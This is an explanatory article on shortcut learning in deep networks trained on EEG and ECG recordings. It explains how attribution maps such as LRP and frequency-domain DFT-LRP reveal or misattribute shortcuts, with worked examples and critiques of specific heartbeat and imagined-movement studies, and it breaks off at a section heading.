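# Shortcut learning in deep models for EEG and ECG, and what attribution maps show of it

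## EEG, ECG, shortcuts and attribution maps: the background

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp to study the brain. Electrocardiography (ECG) records the heart's voltages on the skin of the chest and limbs. Researchers train deep neural networks to infer diagnoses, intended movements, emotions and much else from these recordings, and they often report test accuracies above 90%. Part of that accuracy comes from the intended physiology and part from shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the collected data but isn't the intended physiology, such as an eye movement, the identity of the patient or the make of the recording device. One tool for finding shortcuts is an attribution map, which scores each part of a signal by how much it contributed to the network's output. The other main tool, a cruder one, is to change the data or the way of testing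 and check whether the accuracy drops.

### What the recordings measure

A single nerve cell in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, produces a voltage far too small to detect through the skull. An electrode picks up the summed voltage of tens of thousands of cells that lie parallel to one another and are active at the same time, according to the review *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*. An amplifier measures the voltage difference between each scalp electrode and a reference electrode, which is often placed at the ear. The trace from one electrode is called a channel. *Source-level motion artifact suppression in wearable electrodes* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard layout of 19 electrodes. The electrode names give the region (F for frontal, O for occipital, Fp for the frontal pole, on the forehead) and the side, with odd numbers on the left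 and even numbers on the right.

The heart's signal is larger and far more regular than the brain's. Each beat begins in a patch of tissue called the sinoatrial node and spreads through the two upper chambers, the atria, which shows on the trace as a small bump, the P wave. The two lower chambers, the ventricles, activate next, producing a sharp spike, the QRS complex, whose tall middle point is the R peak. The T wave marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. Oporto, Mauricio and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia*, report that a typical cycle lasts about one second and spans about 2 millivolts.

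A standard clinical ECG has ten electrodes and twelve leads. A lead here is a voltage difference, not a wire. Lead I, for instance, is the left arm minus the right arm, and each chest lead (V1 to V6) is one chest electrode minus the average of three limb electrodes, as defined in *Improved delineation model of a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram*. A loose electrode on one arm therefore disturbs several leads at once.

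Scalp electrodes pick up voltage from any source that reaches them, and the eye is a strong source. The front of the eye is electrically positive and the back is negative, so the surrounding field turns with the eye. Huang and colleagues give 5 to 20 microvolts per degree of gaze for electrodes around the eyes, so a ten-degree glance to the side produces 50 to 200 microvolts. EEG itself ranges from 5 to 300 microvolts. The effect weakens with distance from the eyes, but the forehead electrodes are close enough to pick up much of it.

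Chewing, swallowing and talking add muscle voltages to the EEG, as *The Effect of Processing Techniques on the Classification Accuracy* notes. The heart adds nearly regular spikes in several channels, and sweating adds slow trends; *Quantifying synchrony patterns in the EEG of Alzheimer’s patients* describes steps to remove both. Filtering by frequency only partly helps, because eye movements occupy roughly 3 to 15 hertz (cycles per second), according to *Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity*, and that range contains the theta and alpha rhythms (4–8 and 8–13 hertz) on which many EEG studies depend.

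An artefact is a part of the recording that does not come from the organ under study. An artefact that occurs equally often in every class mostly makes a network's task harder. One that occurs more often in one class than in another makes the task easier, but the network may then learn to predict the class from the artefact instead of from the organ's signal.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but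 does no better than random guessing when the shapes change places, because it had learned to use position. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, so people have to decide which one is the intended solution.

They also describe a medical case in which a classifier detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

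Shortcuts are also commonly called Clever Hans strategies, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head. Its answers were right 89% of the time when it could see the questioner and 6% of the time when blinders blocked its view.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) helped to spread the name "Clever Hans" in machine learning. Its central case is an older type of image classifier, a Fisher vector model, that recognised horses in a standard photo collection with excellent accuracy. Attribution maps put most of the relevance in the lower left corner of some horse pictures, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and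 nobody had noticed. The maps led the researchers to suspect that the model relied on the tag, and they confirmed this by editing images. When they cut the tag out, the "horse" score dropped considerably. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse".

### Why brain and heart recordings invite shortcuts

Physiological datasets contain few people but many examples, because researchers cut each recording into short segments and use each segment as a training or test example. In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) used a typical dementia dataset of 88 people, whose recordings gave 17,252 four-second segments, or nearly 200 per person. All of a person's segments have the same diagnosis, so the sample size for studying what dementia does to an EEG is 88, however many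 segments the network trains on.

People also differ from one another in lasting ways. Foundation models are large networks pretrained on many unlabelled recordings so that they can later be adapted to particular tasks. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) measured how much of the variation in three such models' internal representations was associated with the person's identity. Across four datasets, the share was 13 to 89 times what random numbers would give, and adapting the models to the task raised it further in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. A network therefore nearly always has a cue to identity available, even before it is used for diagnosis.

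The signal also drifts over time as electrode gel dries, skin sweats, and the person gets drowsy, so two segments from the same minute resemble each other more than two segments an hour apart. If an experimenter records all of one condition first and all of the other afterwards, a model can use this slow drift to distinguish the conditions.

Labels can also be tied to a recording site or session. *CRCC* (2026), a study of depression detection from EEG across several sites, reports that at one site the depressed patients' recordings were clearly separated from the other data, which inflated the accuracy of models that used that site alone. The separation may have nothing to do with depression. Any variable that varies with the label, such as site, age, device or time of recording, is a confound, and a network that can detect a confound can use it as a shortcut.

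### Splits, and what a test score leaves open

How much any of this inflates a score depends on how the researchers split their data into training and test sets. In a segment-wise split, they shuffle the segments, so segments from the same person end up in both sets. In a subject-wise split, which ECG papers call an inter-patient split, all of a person's data goes into one set. Under a segment-wise split, a network can recognise a person from the training data and repeat that person's diagnosis. It can also score higher because neighbouring segments are nearly identical, and one may be in the training set while the other is in the test set.

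Del Pup and colleagues compared segment-wise and subject-wise splits using four established networks and three tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. Under a segment-wise split, three of the four networks came close to 100% on both disease tasks. Under a subject-wise split, the best network reached a median of 85.4% at distinguishing Parkinson's patients from healthy controls, where chance is 50%. On the three-class dementia data, where chance is 33%, the best median was 58.1%.

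The third task was to distinguish real from imagined movements of the left and right fist. Every person contributed data to every class, so recognising the person helps little, and the gap between the two splits was much smaller. This fits the explanation that the models recognise the person, though the comparison does not separate that effect from the similarity of neighbouring segments.

Lin and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation of a foundation model on a public chronic-stress dataset of 17 people, which reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 with the same people in training and test. That was the best of four random splits of the data; the worst gave 0.67. When Lin and colleagues tested on people who were not in the training data, three foundation models and five classical methods scored between 0.43 and 0.50, which is chance or slightly below.

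A subject-wise split prevents a network from scoring well by recognizing people whose recordings it was trained on, but it can still use other shortcuts. If the patients in a collection are older than the controls, a network that estimates age will also do well on new people from the same collection. Lin and colleagues list three possible explanations for a high score under a subject-wise split: the network has found a real marker of the disease, it uses stable personal traits that happen to go with the label in this group of people, or it uses an inseparable mixture of both. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. As in the star-and-moon problem, the test data share the regularity that makes the shortcut work.

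*How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) measures a shortcut in datasets whose designers assigned one emotion to each video clip. A network that can identify the clip from the EEG can give the correct emotion label without detecting the emotion itself. The shortcut also works on new people, because they watch the same clips.

Xu and Plataniotis tested three published networks on people and clips that were both withheld from training. For comparison, they tested the same people on clips that had appeared in training, so the two tests differed only in whether the clips were new. They also subtracted the drop in accuracy that the procedure produces with shuffled labels. In all eight combinations of network and task, accuracy fell on new clips, by 2 to 44 percentage points. The true drop could be larger, because they retrained only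 the final classifier, and the rest of each network had already trained on every clip.

High accuracy on a test set is therefore evidence only against the shortcuts that fail on that test set. Someone has to think of a shortcut before they can design a test where it fails. Attribution maps are attractive because they might reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of, as they did with the copyright tag.

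### How attribution methods compute relevance

Let x = (x_1, …, x_d) be one input, where each x_i is the voltage in one channel or lead at one moment, and let f(x) be the network's output score for a class. An attribution method assigns each x_i a number R_i, its relevance. The methods are easiest to compare on a model so small that the right answer seems obvious. One such model has two input values with weights 3 and −1, so f(x) = 3x_1 − x_2. For the input (2, 1), the output is 5.

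The simplest method takes the gradient:

R_i = ∂f/∂x_i

The gradient with respect to x_i is the rate at which the output changes when x_i changes a little. In the example, the gradient is (3, −1). A map made from plain gradients, often with the signs dropped, is called a saliency map. Lapuschkin and colleagues object that the gradient describes how the output would vary locally and does not explain the output itself. The example supports their objection, because the gradient is also (3, −1) for the input (0, 1), where x_1 adds nothing to the output.

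Multiplying the gradient by the input repairs this:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The result is (6, −1), which sums to the output, 5. The first input contributed 6 and the second took 1 away.

With a real network the gradient changes from place to place, and its value at x may be a poor guide. Suppose an output rises in step with a single input until the input reaches 1, and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the output is 1 and would be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input:

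R_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

For the flat curve with a baseline of 0, this gives the correct value of 1. The relevance scores sum to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. In the two-input example, a baseline of (0, 0) again gives (6, −1). A baseline of (1, 1) gives (3, 0), which sums to 3 because the output at the baseline is 2. The map therefore depends on the baseline, and no baseline is obviously right for physiological signals. A convenient choice is a flat line at zero volts, which no living heart or brain produces.

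Occlusion does without gradients. It removes or perturbs a part of the input and measures the effect at the output, as Anders, Weber and colleagues describe in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020):

R_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by b_i)

The example gives (6, −1) again when the replacement value is zero. On real recordings, blanking out a longer stretch or a whole channel makes more sense, because changing one sample among thousands rarely makes a visible difference.

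Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. The rule for each step is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

Here j indexes the neurons of a layer and i those of the layer below. R_j is the relevance that neuron j has already received, and z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to the activation of neuron j, in the simplest version the activation of i times the weight between them. The fraction is neuron i's share of the total contribution to j, and the relevance of j is divided among the neurons below in proportion to these shares. Because the shares add up to 1, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, at least approximately in practice, and the scores at the input sum to the output.

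The example has only one step. The contributions are z_1 = 2 · 3 = 6 and z_2 = 1 · (−1) = −1, which sum to 5. The output neuron has relevance 5, so the inputs receive (6/5) · 5 = 6 and (−1/5) · 5 = −1. The map is (6, −1), the same as the one from gradient times input. This agreement is expected because, as Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, several popular methods, including basic LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline, reduce to input times weight for a purely linear function.

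In deep networks the methods give different maps, and so do variants of a single method. One LRP variant that Anders and colleagues describe multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, where γ is a number the user sets. With γ = 1, the contributions in the example become 2 · 6 = 12 and −1, and the map changes to about (5.45, −0.45), which still sums to 5. Summing to the output is a useful property, but many maps have it, and finding out which of them reflect what a network uses takes tests on signals where the answer is known.

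### From scores to scalp maps and mean beats

A four-second EEG segment with 19 channels and 125 samples per second, the format of the dementia task above, yields 9,500 relevance scores. These are too many to read one by one, so researchers average them. For EEG they commonly average over time, which leaves one value per channel, and draw the values as colours on a scalp map, an outline of the head seen from above.

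The heartbeat is a natural unit for summarizing an ECG attribution map because it repeats. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) cut out the segment of the map from 300 milliseconds before each R peak to 500 milliseconds after it, then merge the segments into one representative beat. They can then compare these beats across patients with the same disease. Collapsing a map over time instead gives one value per lead, the ECG counterpart of an EEG scalp map.

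Averaging can remove information that would reveal a shortcut. Positive relevance in one half-second and negative relevance in the next can cancel out unless the researcher takes absolute values first. Averaging over time can also hide a brief event, such as one blink in a long segment. A mean beat preserves whatever happens at a fixed point in the heart's cycle but blurs everything else, including a burst of electrode noise that arrives at random moments.

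Even a faithful attribution map without any averaging is hard to check by eye. If a map highlights a copyright tag in a photograph, anyone can see that something is wrong, but a point on a voltage trace has no such obvious meaning. Vielhaben and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies a pure sine wave by its frequency. A map over time will mark some of the peaks and troughs, but which ones it marks doesn't matter, because frequency is a property of the whole wave.

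Under most rules for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the relevance of a sample is its voltage multiplied by some factor. Relevance is therefore zero wherever the trace crosses zero, even if the network depends heavily on the wave around that point.

Scalp maps are ambiguous in a different way. High relevance at the forehead electrodes is equally consistent with a network that uses signals from the frontal brain and one that uses signals from the eyes. ECG maps are somewhat easier to interpret, since cardiologists know which wave should matter for which disease. But relevance on the QRS complex doesn't show whether the network uses the complex's height, width or timing, or a slow component of the whole signal. Seeing that slow component requires converting the relevance from the time domain to the frequency domain.

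## A heartbeat classifier that weighs the average level of the signal

Vielhaben and colleagues developed a way to convert relevance from time to frequency and tried it on a network that sorts heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. In the time domain, the relevance fell on the QRS complex, where a cardiologist would also look. In the frequency domain, the largest value often fell on the signal's average level, which cardiologists don't look for. Vielhaben and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a Clever Hans strategy. The conversion is sound, and later methods build on it, but the conclusion about the network is much less certain because this kind of map can give the average level most of the relevance even when the average is the same in every class.

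### The MIT-BIH database and the network

The heartbeats come from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard benchmark for ECG classifiers. Jones, Deligianni and Dalton (2022), in *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps*, describe it as 48 half-hour recordings of 47 people, made from 1975 to 1979 with two channels and 360 samples per second. Cardiologists labelled every beat, more than 100,000 in total. The beats come from few people, and scores tend to drop sharply on patients who were not in a network's training data.

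Vielhaben and colleagues prepared the beats with the method from *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018). It keeps only lead II, at 125 samples per second, divides the recording into ten-second windows, and rescales each window so that its lowest voltage becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. It then finds T, the median time between R peaks in the window, and cuts out a piece 1.2 T long for each R peak. Each piece is padded with zeros to a fixed length, here 1500 milliseconds, or about 188 samples. As a result, no value in any beat is negative, and beats from a faster heart get more zeros.

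The five classes follow an American standard for medical instruments:

- normal beats, together with some conduction blocks and escape beats
- premature beats that start above the ventricles
- beats that start in the ventricles
- fusions of a normal and a ventricular beat
- paced and unclassifiable beats

The small network has three convolutional layers that slide short filters along the trace and three dense layers that combine the results into one score per class. Its 95.3% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds if the test set has the usual mix of beats, because normal beats far outnumber all others in this database.

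### From relevance in time to relevance in frequency

Any signal x_0, …, x_(N−1) is a sum of N waves:

x_n = Σ_k r_k · cos(2πkn/N − φ_k), with k running from 0 to N − 1

Here k is the number of cycles the wave completes over the whole signal, r_k is its amplitude and φ_k is its phase, which determines where the peaks fall. In a beat of 1.5 seconds, k = 1 corresponds to 0.67 hertz and k = 10 to 6.7 hertz. The wave with k = 0 is a constant, the mean of the signal. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) computes the amplitudes and phases from the samples.

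A network that takes samples as input has no layer where LRP could assign relevance to waves. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore put two extra layers in front of it, which together they call a virtual inspection layer. The first converts the samples into waves, and the second adds the waves up to recover the samples. The network's input is unchanged, so its outputs stay the same. LRP can then carry the relevance back to the waves between the two layers.

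This takes one more application of the LRP rule. The layer that restores the samples only adds, so the contribution of wave k to sample n is

z_kn = r_k · cos(2πkn/N − φ_k)

and the contributions to sample n sum to x_n. The ordinary map over time has already given sample n a relevance R_n. Wave k receives the share z_kn/x_n of it. Summing over all samples gives the relevance of the wave:

R_k = Σ_n (z_kn / x_n) · R_n = r_k · Σ_n cos(2πkn/N − φ_k) · R_n/x_n

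The fraction R_n/x_n is the relevance per unit of voltage at sample n. If the map over time is gradient times input, this fraction is the gradient. A wave then gets high relevance if it is strong in the signal and its peaks fall where more voltage raises the output. If x_n is zero, the method sets the fraction to zero.

The conversion neither creates nor destroys relevance. Adding up R_k over all waves and swapping the order of the sums gives

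Σ_k R_k = Σ_n [Σ_k r_k · cos(2πkn/N − φ_k)] · R_n/x_n = Σ_n x_n · R_n/x_n = Σ_n R_n

because the expression in square brackets is the signal itself. The whole step needs only the signal and its finished map over time, so it costs almost nothing and requires no retraining. Vielhaben and colleagues call the combination DFT-LRP. A variant applies it to short windows of the signal and yields a map over time and frequency together.

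### Tests on tones and spoken digits

To test DFT-LRP where the right answer is known, Vielhaben and colleagues built signals out of sine waves and trained a small network to recognise which of four frequencies were present, in any combination from none to all four. The network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have used those frequencies. They scored each attribution method by the share of positive relevance that fell on the frequencies that defined the class. DFT-LRP scored 0.94 with little added noise and 0.80 with a lot, while the plain gradient scored 0.51 and 0.46.

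Gradient times input and integrated gradients, converted in the same way, scored exactly as well as LRP. The network was so nearly linear that all three methods gave the same results, so the test supports the conversion rather than LRP in particular. Scores dropped under heavy noise because some relevance fell above the frequency range of the sine waves, and the drop disappeared when the researchers ignored those frequencies. The windowed variant did worse. Its score fell to 0.36 even at low noise when windows were a tenth of the signal long, because a short window can't separate neighbouring frequencies.

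These signals are sums of sine waves, so they average to about zero. The test therefore doesn't show how the map treats a signal with a large constant offset, which limits what we can learn from it about heartbeats.

For the audio test, Vielhaben and colleagues planted a shortcut in recordings of digits spoken by 60 people. They added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, only to the recordings of "zero". A network trained on these data reached about 94% accuracy. It also classified 98% of recordings with added noise as "zero", whatever the digit, which shows that it had learned to use the noise.

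The frequency map was consistent with this. Relevance was concentrated below 50 hertz for this network, but on the pitch of the voice and its multiples for a network trained on clean recordings. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that only the frequency map reveals the strategy. That seems a little strong, since they also report that the map over time put relevance on the silence before and after the digit, which shouldn't help anyone recognise it. The frequency map added information about the kind of sound involved.

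### Zero frequency in the heartbeats

For the ECG network, Vielhaben and colleagues first show the maps of one normal beat. In the time map, the relevance is on the QRS complex. The windowed variant also places it there, at around k = 10, or 6.7 hertz, which is close to the broad 8-hertz peak they cite as typical of a normal QRS complex. The plain frequency map instead has a large part of the total relevance at k = 0.

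They then noted which k had the highest relevance for each beat in the test set. It was k = 0 for 44.3% of all beats, and for a larger share of the normal ones. Some other frequency had the highest relevance for more than half of the beats, so the paper is wrong to describe the k = 0 beats as "a majority of samples".

Counting how often each frequency has the most relevance is also a weak measure, because with so many frequencies, the top one may hold only a modest part of the total. The QRS complex is a narrow spike, which spreads over many frequencies, so its total relevance can exceed the mean's even when its relevance at each k is lower than the mean's.

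The formula also splits the relevance of every ordinary frequency into two halves, because wave k and wave N − k are identical at the sampled moments. The mean appears only once, with its full relevance. The paper doesn't mention adding the halves together before the count. If nobody added them, the other frequencies were compared with the mean at half their relevance.

The scaling of the data also favours the mean. When no sample is negative, the mean's amplitude r_k is at least as large as that of any other wave in the sum, whatever the network. Since R_k is r_k multiplied by a term that depends on the network, the mean starts with an advantage in every beat.

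### A mean that decides nothing

An extreme example is a model with four input samples and weights (0, 1, 0, 1), which adds the second and fourth samples. For the signal (1, 3, 1, 3), the output is 6 and the relevance over time is (0, 3, 0, 3). Dividing the relevance by the signal gives (0, 1, 0, 1), the relevance per unit of voltage.

The signal consists of a constant 2 plus the alternating wave (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is k = 2 when N = 4. The formula gives

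R_0 = 2 · (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 4

R_2 = (−1) · 0 + 1 · 1 + (−1) · 0 + 1 · 1 = 2

The total is 6, as it should be, and the mean receives two thirds of it.

Now suppose the task is to tell (1, 3, 1, 3) from (3, 1, 3, 1). The outputs are 6 and 2, so a threshold at 4 separates the classes. Both signals have a mean of 2, which adds 4 to each output. Only the alternating wave decides the class, by adding 2 to one output and subtracting 2 from the other. Yet the mean gets the highest relevance for both signals. The count that produced the 44.3% would therefore give this model 100%, even though it has no shortcut.

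If we subtract 2 from every sample of every signal and add a constant 4 to the output to compensate, each signal gets the same output as before, but the relevance of the mean, R_0, drops from 4 to 0.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) did this with a real network and images of handwritten digits. The researchers shifted all pixel values from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0. They then adjusted the first layer's biases, the fixed numbers that each neuron adds to its input, so that the network's output for every image stayed the same. The plain gradient gave identical maps before and after the shift, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones. Integrated gradients with an all-black image as the baseline also gave identical maps, because the value for black shifted with the data.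 Its maps did change when the researchers added a chequered pattern to every image instead of a constant.

The heartbeat map correctly shows that the mean contributes a lot to the output relative to a flat line at zero. But the mean is a shortcut only if it helps predict the label, and a contribution that is the same for every class can't do that. The mean's larger share among normal beats doesn't establish that it is a shortcut, because each class has its own output score, and the same offset can contribute more to one score than to another.

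The form of the input can also affect a map in less clear-cut ways. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two identical networks on pictures of the same heartbeats, with and without a colour fill under part of the trace. The fill made the maps of nearly all eight attribution methods more stable under small disturbances. LRP maps were unstable with or without it. But the two networks also differed greatly in accuracy, so some of the change in the maps probably reflects a difference in what the networks had learned.

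### Padding, heart rate and the level of the trace

The average level of a padded beat depends on heart rate as well as voltage. At 60 beats per minute, T is 1000 milliseconds, so a piece holds 1200 milliseconds of signal and 300 of zeros. At 100 beats per minute, it holds 720 milliseconds of signal and 780 of zeros. If the recorded part averages 0.3 in both cases, the means of the padded pieces are 0.24 and 0.14. A network that responds to the mean may therefore in effect be responding to heart rate, a physiological measure that every cardiologist checks.

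Heart rate is still a poor substitute for what the labels describe. The recipe uses the median interval of the whole ten-second window, so a premature beat gets the same length as its regular neighbours. The amount of padding therefore reflects how fast the heart was beating during that window and doesn't show whether a given beat came early.

Jones and colleagues cut their beats differently, halfway to the neighbouring beat on each side, so the length of a segment does reflect whether the beat came early. They also padded with zeros. For normal and atrial premature beats, their saliency maps highlighted the QRS complex in one lead and the end of the segment in the other, which they suggest was "possibly to determine the length of the heartbeat". This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it. An LRP map could not have highlighted the zeros themselves, because LRP always gives them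 zero relevance.

*Inter- and intra- patient ECG heartbeat classification for arrhythmia detection* (2018) avoids padding by resizing every beat to 280 samples. This removes the link between the number of zeros and the mean, but it stretches some beats more than others.

The mean also depends on the rest of the ten-second window. If the voltages in a window run from −0.3 to 1.2 millivolts, with the resting level at 0, rescaling moves the resting level to 0.2. If a single ventricular beat in that window dips to −1.3 millivolts, the resting level becomes 0.52 instead, and the mean of every beat in the window rises with it. A network could therefore learn to associate a high level with an abnormal beat nearby. An electrode artefact that dipped equally low would raise the level by the same amount.

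The mean of a padded beat therefore depends on heart rate, the shape of the wave, the neighbouring beats and the quality of the recording. Some of this is legitimate information, though the mean is an odd way for the network to get it. Even if the network relies on the mean, we would need to know which of these factors it picks up before calling this a Clever Hans strategy.

### An experiment that could decide

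Subtracting the mean from each beat and checking whether the predictions change can mislead in the same way as the map. In the four-sample model, subtracting the mean from (1, 3, 1, 3) leaves (−1, 1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 6 to 2. This is below the threshold, so the model misclassifies the signal, even though the mean carried no information about the class. The model fails because no signal in its data had a mean of zero.

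A fairer test would swap means between real beats. The researcher would shift the recorded part of a normal beat until its mean matches that of a ventricular beat and, as a control, repeat this with the mean of another normal beat. If the network uses the level as a cue, the ventricular mean should move predictions towards the ventricular class, and the control should have little effect. In the four-sample model, a swap correctly changes nothing. To separate the effect of the level from that of heart rate, the researcher would also need to vary the number of zeros while adjusting the recorded part to keep the overall mean constant.

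An easier check is to train a simple classifier on the mean alone. If it does no better than always predicting "normal", the mean isn't much of a shortcut in these data, although it could still help when combined with other features.

Another useful test would be to retrain the network on beats with the mean removed. If the accuracy stayed near 95.3%, the network would not need the mean, though the original network might still have used it. The retrained network's frequency map would not be evidence either way. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* that LRP by construction gives no relevance to a component whose value is zero. The entry at k = 0 would therefore be empty whatever the network had learned.

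Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for the heartbeat network, so the finding is still a plausible suspicion, as it was in the 2023 paper.

### Newer maps over frequency

Later work has mostly tried to improve the maps, and some of it bears on the problem of the mean. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) extend integrated gradients to any representation that can be converted back into the original signal, including frequency. They show that for the Fourier transform their method is equivalent to a virtual inspection layer, except that its formula includes the baseline explicitly, so amplitudes are measured from the baseline rather than from zero.

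With a flat line at 2 as the baseline, the mean in the four-sample model gets a relevance of 0 and the alternating wave gets all of the remaining 2, as one would want. For heartbeats, a sensible baseline might be a flat line at the average level of the whole dataset. The map would then show how much a beat's departure from that level matters. But Kechris and colleagues used a baseline of zero in their experiments and left the effect of other choices to future work.

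Another group of methods masks parts of a signal's frequency content and measures how the network's output changes. *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to networks that take raw EEG. Earlier EEG studies had typically replaced one frequency band at a time with random noise. Wang and colleagues object that the brain's rhythms depend on one another, and that a signal with one band replaced by noise doesn't resemble any real recording, so the network's response to it may mean little.

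Their method learns a mask, with a number between 0 and 1 for each frequency, that covers as much as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original one. A second small network fills in the covered frequencies and is penalized when the result differs from the recordings of the most similar person in the training data. This is similar to swapping means, since both replace the original value with a plausible one instead of a zero. A possible weakness is that the second network receives the full original signal, so it could restore some of the information that the mask removes.

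Frehr and colleagues learn masks over time and frequency together, with penalties that favour small, smooth regions. They tested the masks on artificial telephone tones, where each class is a pair of frequencies sounding at one moment, alongside up to four distracting ones. On average, 97% of the learned masks' two highest-ranked entries were correct, compared with 93% for FreqRISE, a method that averages over thousands of random masks, and 84% for LRP.

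On sleep EEG, no method scored best on every measure, and one result gives reason to be wary of the usual scores. When Frehr and colleagues restored frequencies in FreqRISE's order of relevance, the network's average probability for the correct sleep stage quickly reached 0.95, although the network is only 80% accurate on the complete signals. FreqRISE had apparently found combinations of frequencies that push the network towards the right answer, which may not be the ones it uses on the whole signal.

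Kechris and colleagues also checked their maps by deleting parts of the input. In a network that estimated heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist, removing the roughly 3% of frequencies with the highest relevance changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while removing the same share of time points changed it by 10. In one example where the estimate was off by 27 beats per minute, the relevance was on frequencies unrelated to the heart, similar to interference from arm movements.

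For a network that detects epileptic seizures, they represented the EEG differently, as statistically independent components, which tend to separate brain activity from muscle activity and other interference. In the recording they show, the component with most of the seizure activity received the most relevance, and the components with muscle activity received hardly any. Across recordings, removing the top component changed the network's seizure probability by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.01 for a randomly chosen component. A random component is a weak baseline, though, because it may well contain substantial muscle artefacts, as 11 of the 19 components did in the recording they show.

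## An imagined-movement classifier that relies on eye-related electrodes

Unlike the heartbeat study, *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) tests a suspected shortcut. The network uses EEG to classify whether a person is moving, or imagining moving, the left or the right fist. The attribution maps put much of the relevance near the eyes and at the sides of the head, and little above the part of the brain that controls the hands. When the researchers retrained the network without ten electrodes at the sides of the head, its median balanced accuracy fell from 73.6% to 53.0%, where chance is 50%. The network therefore depends on those electrodes for most of its above-chance accuracy, but it is much harder to say whether it picks up eye movements from them.

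### A target on one side of the screen

Telling left from right hand movements is a standard task for brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn EEG into commands. Moving a hand, or imagining the movement, weakens certain rhythms between about 8 and 30 hertz over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the brain. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the useful signal at central electrodes, such as C3 on the left and C4 on the right.

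The recordings come from the PhysioNet EEG Motor Movement/Imagery Dataset, which covers 109 people recorded with 64 electrodes. *Automated Classification of L/R Hand Movement EEG Signals using Advanced Feature Extraction* (2013) describes the procedure. A target appears on the left or right side of a screen, and the person opens and closes the fist on that side until the target disappears. In other runs, the person only imagines the movement. Each person did three two-minute runs of each version.

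The label always matches the side of the screen where a target has just appeared, and people tend to look at new targets. The front of the eye is electrically positive, so a glance to the left makes the left side of the face more positive and the right side more negative. This happens in everyone, and the people in the test set looked at the same targets, so a subject-wise split does not remove the shortcut.

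Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues cut out four-second trials and pooled real and imagined movements. They excluded three people whose recordings deviated from the specifications and divided the other 106 at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The test set therefore has only ten or eleven people.

### LaBraM

The network is LaBraM, a foundation model that Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024) introduced in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*. They pretrained versions with 5.8, 46 and 369 million parameters on about 2,500 hours of EEG from around 20 datasets. According to *MAGE* (2026), only the smallest pretrained version is available, and it is the one used in this study.

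LaBraM cuts each channel into one-second patches, so a four-second trial with 64 channels gives 256 patches. Convolutional layers turn each patch into a vector, and the model adds learned vectors that encode its electrode and time. Twelve attention layers then combine information across patches.

The pretraining has two stages. First, a separate network called a tokenizer learns to replace each patch with the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed-size list of learned patterns. A decoder has to recover the strength and phase of the patch's frequencies from that entry. Jiang and colleagues chose frequencies because their attempts to reconstruct the raw voltages failed to converge. In the second stage, LaBraM learns to predict the codebook entries of hidden patches from the visible ones.

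This procedure does not separate brain signals from eye signals. A blink produces a large signal at many electrodes at once, so a model that can represent blinks will fill in hidden patches better.

For the fist task, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues compared three ways of using LaBraM. They finetuned all its weights, froze the pretrained weights and trained only a new classifier on top, or trained the whole network from scratch. They repeated each method five times, for a total of 15 runs.

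### LRP through attention layers

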